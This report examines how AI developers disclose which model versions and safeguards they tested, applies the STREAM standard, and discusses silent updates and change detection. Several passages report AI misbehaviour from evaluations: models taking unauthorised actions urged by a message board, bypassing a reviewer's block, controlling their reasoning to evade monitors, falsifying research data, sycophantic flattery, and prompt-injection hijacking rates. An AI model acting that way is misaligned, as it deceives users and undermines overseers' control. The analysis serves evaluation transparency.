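The drawback is that the argument about one model can be spread over several documents. Anthropic assesses Opus 5's alignment risk by referring to a risk update for Mythos Preview and a later revision in the card for Fable 5. It concludes that the risk is "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Someone who reads only the Opus 5 card gets the conclusion and the recent evidence but has to look elsewhere for much of the reasoning.

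### Why tendencies need separate tests

Siblings often differ in general ability. More training or a larger network tends to help with many tasks at once, so a weaker model usually stays weaker on a similar test. But developers adjust tendencies, such as how readily a model refuses or deceives, during training and can push them in either direction. A small model may refuse harmless requests because it can't tell them from harmful ones, and a stronger model may break a rule that a weaker one wouldn't think to break.

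OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and Luna used the same types of data and training as Astra, but the three don't behave alike:

| GPT-6 family | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology jailbreaks resisted | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Cyber jailbreaks resisted | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Tried to contact apparent peers on a message board | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Carried out an unauthorised action from the board | 0% | 11% | 0% |

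Luna resisted biology jailbreaks less often than Sol but resisted cyber jailbreaks more often. In the message-board test, the models came across posts that encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information. The middle model did worst, so neither the strongest nor the weakest model's results could have represented its behavior. Luna found the board in 76% of runs and the others in at least 96%, but the percentages above count only runs in which the model found the board.

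The order of sibling models can also change between generations. In a test where a reviewing model had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. In the GPT-6 family, Luna was the only model that tried, and it never succeeded. A developer that used the GPT-5.6 results to assume the smaller model, Luna, was safer on this point would have been wrong about GPT-6.

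Sibling models can also differ on ordinary content. OpenAI's August update compared the GPT-5.6 models with the previous production model in ChatGPT. Luna differed significantly from that model only on gore, while Sol differed significantly on both gore and disallowed sexual content.

The same caution applies to a distilled version, which is trained on a larger model's outputs, and to a quantized one, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Either could keep most of the original's ability but refuse slightly different requests. An average benchmark score wouldn't show that change, so the developer should rerun its refusal and deception tests on the version it sells.

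Anthropic tested Opus 5's tendencies directly in a behavioural audit, where the model did better than Mythos 5 on most alignment measures, and separately tested how well it could act covertly. OpenAI also ran most of its alignment tests on Luna, but it left Luna out of its tests of how well a model can control its written reasoning, which could help the model hide something from a monitor. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases at a comparable length, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 23.2%. Controlling written reasoning is closer to an ability than a tendency, so a bounding argument for Luna would be reasonable, but OpenAI gives only its past practice as the reason for leaving Luna out.

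## How reports disclose that tested and deployed versions differ

Readers can question OpenAI's case for Luna and Anthropic's case for Opus 5 because both companies disclosed which model they tested. Developers often give much less detail about differences between versions of the same model. Their disclosures range from a one-sentence warning that the product may vary to a measured estimate of the difference.

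### From a general warning to an estimate

A general warning is the least informative form of disclosure. According to Forlini, OpenAI openly says that it obtained Astra's launch scores under the best possible conditions and that the model in ChatGPT may differ slightly. Readers learn that some scores may not carry over to the product, but not which ones, in which direction or by how much.

A statement that covers every test is a little better. All the evaluations in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) used "a near-final release checkpoint". The scores therefore probably come from one set of weights, which xAI probably changed a little before release. xAI also adds a safety reminder and input filters to the model in its API, and readers can't tell from the checkpoint statement whether these were on during the tests.

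A default rule, such as Anthropic's for Opus 5, is more informative, but it works only if the developer labels every exception, because readers can't tell when a label has been left off by mistake. The rule also has to cover all the published scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of eight AI companies, records in what is evidently Anthropic's entry that the company ran its final rounds of safety evaluations on the released version. That is good practice, but a system card may also include results from earlier rounds.

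A developer or an outside tester can also name the checkpoints. SecureBio reported a score of 52.0% on its virology test for an OpenAI model it called "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". The name distinguishes this result from other checkpoints' results, but customers also need to know which product the checkpoint became and how much it changed before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI confirmed which kinds of checkpoint o3's outside assessors had received, but readers also need a label on each result to know which version produced it.

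A disclosure is most useful when it includes an estimate of the difference between the tested and deployed versions, because readers can then apply a result to the deployed model. This estimate was missing in the dispute about o1.

### Criterion 3(i) of STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues made most of these forms into requirements. STREAM, their standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria, and criterion 3(i) is about the versions a developer tested. Its scoring rubric has four parts:

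- **A.** The report must identify which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or make clear that none was.
- **B.** If an evaluation includes any other version, the report must specify which versions had the full set of deployed safeguards and which had a reduced set.
- **C.** If an evaluation doesn't include the deployed model, the report must estimate how far the capability of at least one tested version differs from it.
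- **D.** The labels in each evaluation must be clear and must match the descriptions given under A and B.

A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirements, parts A and B, and a full point for full compliance. Part C counts towards full credit. Judging by the order of the rubric, part D does too, although the main text requires clear labels for every evaluation anyway. McCaslin and colleagues give a developer that tested the deployed model full credit for the minimum, because it has no difference to estimate.

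The estimate can be very simple. McCaslin and colleagues know of no established method, so they accept whichever one seems most reasonable to the developer. The developer could run both versions on an unsaturated benchmark, where scores still have room to rise, or describe how the training differed and what effect that probably had. A brief qualitative description is enough for full credit, so Marlow 2's developer could write that checkpoint 38 had a week less training, mostly in refusals, and that it expects no difference in virology.

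This makes part C easy to meet. STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluations, so a developer gets the same credit for a mistaken estimate as for a correct one. Still, outsiders can dispute an estimate once the developer has published it.

Even a careful label can be ambiguous, as one of the standard's own examples shows. The example describes an invented model with a near-final version dated 1/11/2024 and a final version dated 15/12/2024, which the developer released on 1/20/2025. The second date puts the day first and the third puts the month first, so the near-final version could be either six weeks or eleven months older than the final one, though "near-final" suggests six weeks.

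### The Opus 5 and Astra cards

Anthropic's default rule for Opus 5 nearly meets part A. Unlike the rule in the Opus 4.6 card, it leaves the reader to assume that the final snapshot is the public version, though that assumption seems safe.

Part B is mostly straightforward too. The rule covers the safeguards, and readers can tell from the label "helpful-only" what a version lacks. The label "early snapshot" is less clear. Anthropic used an early snapshot when it asked Opus 5 to plan a protein-design campaign, and readers can tell from the label roughly when in training the snapshot was taken, but not which safeguards it had. An estimate under part C would be most valuable for this experiment, because Anthropic relied on the experiment to rank Opus 5 below Mythos 5, and later training could have fixed the snapshot's excessive checking.

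Whether Anthropic meets part D depends on how strictly a scorer reads the requirement. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer describe its versions once but want a clear label for each evaluation. One scorer might accept Anthropic's default as the label for every unmarked result, while another might require a label beside each result.

In much of its card for Astra, OpenAI describes the safeguards used in each test. It ran the jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, and the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group. It ran the deception tests without a developer prompt that all its own products include. For computer work in realistic offices, it published results with and without a policy, on by default for users, that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol,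 but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Publishing both results is better than a label because readers can see how much the difference in configuration matters for each model.

Some of the labels for Astra's weights are harder to score. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" to measure how often instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The label is enough to score part B but not part A, because a checkpoint with safeguards might not have the released weights.

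Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. "Near-final" implies that these weren't the released weights, which answers part A. "Representative" might pass as a qualitative estimate under part C, but OpenAI gives no reason for it. The checkpoint probably isn't the main uncertainty in Apollo's results. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later training would have to change Astra enormously to close that gap. Apollo was more worried about having only three days to run the tests, and about Astra often recognising them as tests.

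A table can also mix versions of the older models it uses for comparison. OpenAI warns near the start of the Astra card that these models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. For its benchmarks of challenging prompts, OpenAI states that the scores do come from the latest versions, and it uses the same wording in an earlier system card, *GPT-5.5 Instant*. Suppose Marlow 1 scored 50% at launch and a later version of it scores 56%, while Marlow 2 scores 63%. Customers who switch today gain 7 points, but progress between the two launches was 13 points. OpenAI's practice of using later versions suits customers, but where it gives only the general warning, readers can't tell which gain a table shows. A version label beside each older score would fix that.

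### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. They chose some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025. These were published before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer ignored the standard.

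For most of the benchmarks, two of the three researchers scored each criterion independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then settled disagreements together, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for at least one benchmark, and 8 of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. Scores for individual benchmarks were lower. The o3 report met at least partly 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any one benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

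The study is less informative about version disclosure. Of the seven criteria that no report met, Reed and colleagues discuss three: example questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. They don't discuss the ratings for criterion 3(i), which are in a colour-coded chart and a supplementary spreadsheet, so the overall totals shouldn't be taken as a measure of how well the three companies identified their checkpoints.

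In one of the study's examples, which bears on part C, OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that compared two checkpoints on the easier version could have reported no difference and missed a 9-point gap on the harder one. This is why McCaslin and colleagues suggest using a benchmark that isn't saturated.

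### Results that developers leave out

A report can meet criterion 3(i) and still omit most of the versions that the developer tested, since the four parts apply only to versions in the report. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a broader reporting framework based on a review of 52 papers. It includes the question of whether the evaluator ran the test on previous versions of the model without reporting the results. They are concerned about the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish only the results they like. A related STREAM criterion requires a developer to confirm, for full credit, whether the score it reports is the most concerning one it obtained under any testing condition.

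Only the developer can answer these questions. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, but such a tool cannot include unpublished ones. Other people's tests seldom help either, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Unreported checkpoint changes could explain some of those differences, as could different prompts or harnesses.

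Collecting results on this scale can also hide differences between versions. The tool has to match names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which may refer to the same model. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version and "gpt-4" is an alias that OpenAI could point to another version, so combining their results could mix results from different weights.

### Scores that changed after publication

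On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page:

| Score | First version | Around 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
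| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 as Fable's score changed. On an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it was considering going back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

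OpenAI said it withdrew the post for reasons unrelated to the scores. It described the score changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available models perform, and added that most evaluations have noise of a few points. Noise is a poor explanation for the nearly ten-point drop in Fable 5.1's score. A change of source or set-up seems more likely, since OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. A change of setting may also explain why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. The two figures are close to ARC Prize's own results at max and high effort in the Provider Adapter harness.

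Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers who worked on *Evaluation Cards*, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They pointed out that a company can do this quickly and that it helps with marketing. The edits are mixed evidence of benchmaxxing. Some made Astra look better, but OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark (Fable 5.1's by 1.5 points and Opus 5's by 1.9), and the edit that raised Sol's ExploitBench score narrowed Astra's lead.

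Their complaint about missing detail is stronger. They found barely any information in the system card about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. If there were 200 items, a fall from 4.2% to 2% between two independent runs could easily be chance. With 2,000 items, the fall would be about four standard errors, so something other than chance must have caused it. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late revisions, since checkpoints and harnesses are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed when they revise a score.

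OpenAI does more of this in Astra's system card, which opens with a dated change log. In an entry for September 22, OpenAI says it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. The same notice appears beside the scores. A reader who relied on the old scores can therefore learn that they were wrong without searching an archive or news coverage. But the entry doesn't list the old scores or describe the mistake, so the reader can't tell from the entry how large the error was.

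OpenAI handled another revision better. When it updated some of its alignment tests, it kept the original results in the main body, put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, and added a note connecting them. Anyone who has already cited an old number needs to be able to find it, even though replacing it would be tidier. SecureBio's policy is to publish errata for its own reports when it finds an error or changes its opinion.

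A good log entry can be short. For Marlow 2, it could read: "March 9: virology score for the helpful-only version corrected from 71% to 75%. The harness had cut off long answers. Both scores are above our threshold of 65%, so our safeguards don't change."

### A disclosure for Marlow 2

The following disclosure for Marlow 2 would meet all four parts of criterion 3(i). The protocol test and its threshold are invented for this example, and the other scores are consistent with the earlier examples.

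> We tested three versions of Marlow 2. M2-40 has the weights we released on March 3, M2-38 is a checkpoint from six days earlier in training, and M2-35H is a helpful-only version made from checkpoint 35, which we will not release. We ran M2-40 and M2-38 with refusal training, which is the only safeguard in our API, but without the system prompt and classifier that the chat product also uses. M2-35H had no refusal training and no classifier. On 200 virology questions, M2-40 scored 41% and M2-35H scored 75%. In the chat product, with all safeguards on, M2-40 scored 6%. On written laboratory protocols, marked by three virologists, M2-38 scored 31%, below our threshold of 50%. We did not repeat this test on M2-40. On the virology questions that each version attempted, M2-38 was right 74% of the time and M2-40 75%. We estimate that M2-40 would score at most 10 points higher than M2-38 on the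 protocols. We also ran the virology questions on four other checkpoints, and Appendix B gives every score.

The first paragraph covers part A, and the second covers part B. The same names appear beside every result, as part D requires. The estimate for part C allows for the sampling error on the 110 to 120 questions that each version attempted, and it puts M2-40 at 41% or less, safely under the threshold. The estimate is weakest where it extends results from short questions to written protocols. A critic could reasonably argue that the last six days of training improved long answers more than short ones, and the developer would then have to defend its ten points or pay the virologists again. STREAM doesn't require the last paragraph, which answers Reuel and colleagues' question about unreported versions.

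### What fuller disclosure costs

Most of that disclosure takes little time to write. A developer has to know which checkpoint produced a score to interpret it, so adding a label should take only a few seconds. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Part C can take longer, but Marlow 2's developer needed only one more run of an automated test, much less work than another round of expert marking.

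Labels might also save time before a launch. According to Forlini, different research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. If the teams labeled every score with its checkpoint and reasoning level, somebody might notice before publication that a score came from a setting customers can't buy.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A competitor learns almost nothing from a checkpoint name like M2-38. Dates reveal something about the pace of training, and a full list of tested checkpoints with their scores would show how fast the model was improving and perhaps which experiments had failed. A description of the training differences could reveal valuable methods, but a developer that wants to protect them can instead estimate the difference from two scores on a shared benchmark, as in the disclosure for Marlow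 2.

Publishing scores with and without safeguards could also help an attacker. Marlow 2's scores of 41% and 75% show that refusals hide much of what the model knows, so bypassing them would be worth the effort. But a persistent attacker could discover this by trying, while a risk assessor without access to the helpful-only version could not. Publishing instructions for defeating a classifier is much more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to withhold such details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This exception would hardly justify omitting a checkpoint's name, which is of no use to an attacker.

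## Changes to the deployed model after the report

Even a full disclosure describes a model only as it was at release. Suppose customers reach Marlow 2 through the alias "marlow-2", and in May its developer points that alias to checkpoint 43. The March disclosure still describes M2-40 accurately, but the alias no longer gives customers M2-40. The developer could also keep the weights and change the product around them, by rewriting the system prompt, retraining the classifier or routing easy requests to Marlow 2 Small. To save money, it could store the weights at lower numerical precision.

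*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a change to a deployed model silent if it materially affects users' experience and the provider doesn't publicly link it to a named version and a date.

### One name for ten models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, long offered its chat model through its API under the name "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases behind that name over nineteen months, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. Each time, customers got the new model without changing their software. Some releases were large improvements, such as the one in March 2025, which raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In September 2025, DeepSeek replaced the model on the 22nd and again on the 29th, so a researcher testing deepseek-chat throughout that month would have tested three models.

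DeepSeek published a dated entry for each release, so these updates weren't silent in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. A reader can use the date of an old result to work out which model produced it, but the model's name alone isn't enough.

The model behind an API name can change even when the name includes a version number. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview version of V4 Flash with a model of the same size and architecture but with new post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The API name stayed "deepseek-v4-flash". Six weeks later, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

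Aliases are still useful because customers get repairs and improvements automatically. A customer who pins a version, by calling it under a name that always refers to that version, also keeps its faults. But anyone who wants to rely on a published evaluation needs a pinned version, or at least a record of which version the alias pointed to.

### What outsiders can confirm

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and scored each company on up to 29 questions. These are some of the results:

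| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Identifies the evaluated version by a fixed name that customers can call | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served version is the evaluated one | 0 |

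Most of these companies publish safety results but rarely tie them to a particular version. Anthropic came closest, using fixed identifiers and stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall considered this a partial success because some dangerous-capability scores were again the highest across several internal snapshots. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can call "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't connect these names, so an auditor can't tell which dated version produced the safety scores.

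Even with a better label, outsiders couldn't confirm what they are getting. An API can return a precise model name with every answer, but the provider supplies that name, and the customer can't see which weights, system prompt and classifiers the server used. Chat users get even less information. Of the seven companies in the study that run a chat product alongside their API, none disclosed which dated version of the model the chat product was using.

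The study has some weaknesses. One person did all the scoring. A co-author later audited whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the companies independently. Abraham and Bucknall also say in one place that four companies document changes in an existing version's behaviour, and in another that three do. Some scores depend on a strict reading. They count six companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five restrict competing products, which a company might or might not apply to an independent tester.

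The zero in the last row is more reliable, because the researchers went back and searched for counterexamples to every zero. But it reflects only what the companies make public, so a company could keep an excellent internal record of every version it has served and still get no credit.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the missing link isn't a technical problem. Their best evidence is Replicate, which hosts other developers' models and identifies each version by a content hash, a short string computed from the files. If anyone alters the files, the hash changes. A tester can record the hash next to a score, and customers can use it to call the same version months later.

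This shows that a host can keep old versions available under names that it can't quietly reuse. It is weaker evidence that customers can verify which version they are getting, because they still have to trust the host to run the files that match the hash. A developer of a closed chat product would also need to cover the system prompt, classifiers and routing, which it may change separately from the weights.

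### Detecting a change from the answers

Without help from the provider, customers can only study the answers. Asking the same question twice isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random and the same model will often answer differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers from the API with many from a reference, which can be a copy of published weights or answers saved earlier from the same API. The test has five steps:

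1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester sends them to both systems, with the same settings, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from each.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text.
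4. The tester combines the averages into one number:

$$D=\bar m_{RR}+\bar m_{AA}-2\,\bar m_{RA}$$

5. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates $D$, to see how large it gets by chance.

Here $\bar m_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $\bar m_{AA}$ is the average between two API answers, and $\bar m_{RA}$ is the average between a reference answer and an API answer. If the systems are the same, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from a single system, so $D$ is close to zero.

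Suppose reference answers to Marlow 2's prompts match one another at 12 of 50 positions on average, API answers match one another at 13, and mixed pairs match at 10. Then $D=12+13-20=5$. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a $D$ of 5 or more, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, and the tester can conclude that the systems differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. They ran the test on models with reduced precision and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies who generated a text. With ten samples per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

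The test had more than a 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A developer that fine-tunes a model for one purpose may therefore change its answers on unrelated subjects too.

In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model. Nine companies ran them, and all of them offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. On one prompt set, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers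 disclosed this and said they hadn't shared the work with any of the providers before publication.)

One of Replicate's endpoints failed as well. A content hash can show that a version hasn't changed since somebody tested it, but not that the host set it up as the developer intended.

A customer can't tell from a failed test whether the provider reduced the precision, fine-tuned the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the sampling settings. The failure also doesn't show whether the answers got worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two systems correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy ($R^2=0.39$).

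Passing the test is also inconclusive, since a test with 77% power misses nearly a quarter of real differences. A customer who runs it every day at a 5% false-alarm rate will get about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changes.

The test works best for open-weight models, because anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights as a reference. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for Astra. A customer can compare Astra's answers today with answers saved in September and may find a change. But the saved answers came from the same API, so the comparison can't establish that the September version was the one in the system card. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API, but this test also requires a local copy of the model.

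Regular monitoring has become much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimates that monitoring an endpoint for a year costs $146 with model equality testing and $0.14 with its own method, which involves requesting a single token and checking the probabilities the API returns for the possible tokens. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. That proportion may partly reflect which endpoints provide probabilities. When the researchers asked some hosts about the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly.

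For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes searching for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two next tokens. A tiny change in the model can alter how often it picks each token, so a few short answers can help detect the change. In the paper's benchmark, this method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that relies on text alone.

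### Two failures that evaluations missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update included new post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

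Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Over the weekend, user feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have received responses from the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a corrective prompt.

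OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. A model equality test would very probably have detected the new weights, since a little fine-tuning is enough to alter a model's answers. But customers would have learned from the test only that GPT-4o had changed, not that it had become sycophantic.

Anthropic's trouble later that year came from the systems that serve its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's answers during August and early September to three faults:

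- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A faulty setting on one type of chip occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code.
- A new piece of software for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The second and third faults didn't affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, so a test on one platform could have been misleading about another.

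The routing error was especially hard to detect from outside. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, starting on August 5. If the error affected requests independently, a model equality test with 250 answers would have included about two affected ones, far too few to notice. A load-balancing change on August 29 made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests, or about 40 answers in 250. Individual users could be affected much more often than these averages suggest, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

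A developer can't report a problem it doesn't know about, so no disclosure rule would have revealed these faults when they began. Anthropic's remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use, instead of relying on tests before each change.

### When a change requires a new report

Developers' policies and the law set out when a deliberate change needs a new assessment or report. Two real changes are useful for comparing these rules: the GPT-4o update, a further round of training that made the model worse in a way OpenAI hadn't measured, and Anthropic's April 2026 change to a system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After users complained about Claude Code,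 Anthropic's programming product, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

Most of the rules below came into force after the GPT-4o update, so the table shows how they would apply to a similar one today:

| Rule | What triggers it | Shorter answers in Claude Code | An update like GPT-4o's |
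|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model, a major change in deployment conditions, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Good reason to believe that the developer's case for accepting the risks no longer holds | No | Arguable |
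| European Commission's compute threshold | Another company modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not | Depends on the developer's criteria |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, focuses on gains in capability. Neither of these changes made a model more capable, so Anthropic could leave them for its next regular Risk Report. The policy measures gains against models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, so a series of small gains should eventually count. Version 2.0, from October 2024, addressed gradual change more explicitly by requiring a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

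OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers major changes in deployment that make an earlier report inapplicable. The always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra are a good example of such a change. An ordinary edit to a system prompt wouldn't qualify, and the framework covers an incremental update to the weights only if the model becomes unexpectedly capable. These conditions may change, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

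The EU Code goes further by covering a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Its examples of changes that can require an updated report include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer. The developer must finish updating the report before releasing a deliberate change. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

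Whether the Code would cover another GPT-4o update depends on the harm. The Code lists manipulation as a systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that a model that validates a user's worst impulses bears on that risk. The developer could reply that flattery falls well short of manipulation. If the developer won that argument, it wouldn't have to report the change, even if the change affected hundreds of millions of conversations.

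The Commission's threshold instead helps to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. If the original training took $3\times10^{25}$ operations, the modification would have to use more than $10^{25}$ to cross it, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning. A new system prompt uses no training compute. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as a continuation of the same model, so the one-third rule doesn't apply.

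California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. But large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A developer could count every round of training, or only those that raise the model's scores by a certain amount. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments, so it leaves developers much the same discretion.

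These rules are poorly suited to system prompts that contain safeguards. If Anthropic removed the claude.ai instructions that improved Fable 5's handling of self-harm, the model would be no more capable and the change would use no training compute. Self-harm is also outside the main risks in the EU Code. Users could therefore lose an important protection through an edit that meets none of the triggers in the table, unless Anthropic itself treated the edit as a substantial modification.

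### The triggers proposed in *Silent Updates*

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms like "material change" with three triggers. A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if benchmark scores shifted beyond a threshold, refusals changed significantly or a new dangerous capability appeared. A drift trigger would require updated documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed too much. A component trigger would require a log entry whenever the provider changed a component such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing or the model's tools.

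The component trigger is the most useful addition. It would have applied to the word limits in Claude Code on the day Anthropic introduced them, without anyone predicting their effect. Programmers who saw worse results that week could have checked the log and suspected the prompt. The trigger would also cover the removal of self-harm instructions. The main problem may be volume, since a provider that edits its products several times a day could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

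The list of components doesn't include the weights or their numerical precision. A host that switched from 16-bit to 4-bit weights would have to disclose the change only if the answers changed enough or the scores fell. Together AI already publishes the precision of the models it hosts, so adding precision to the list would create little work for other hosts.

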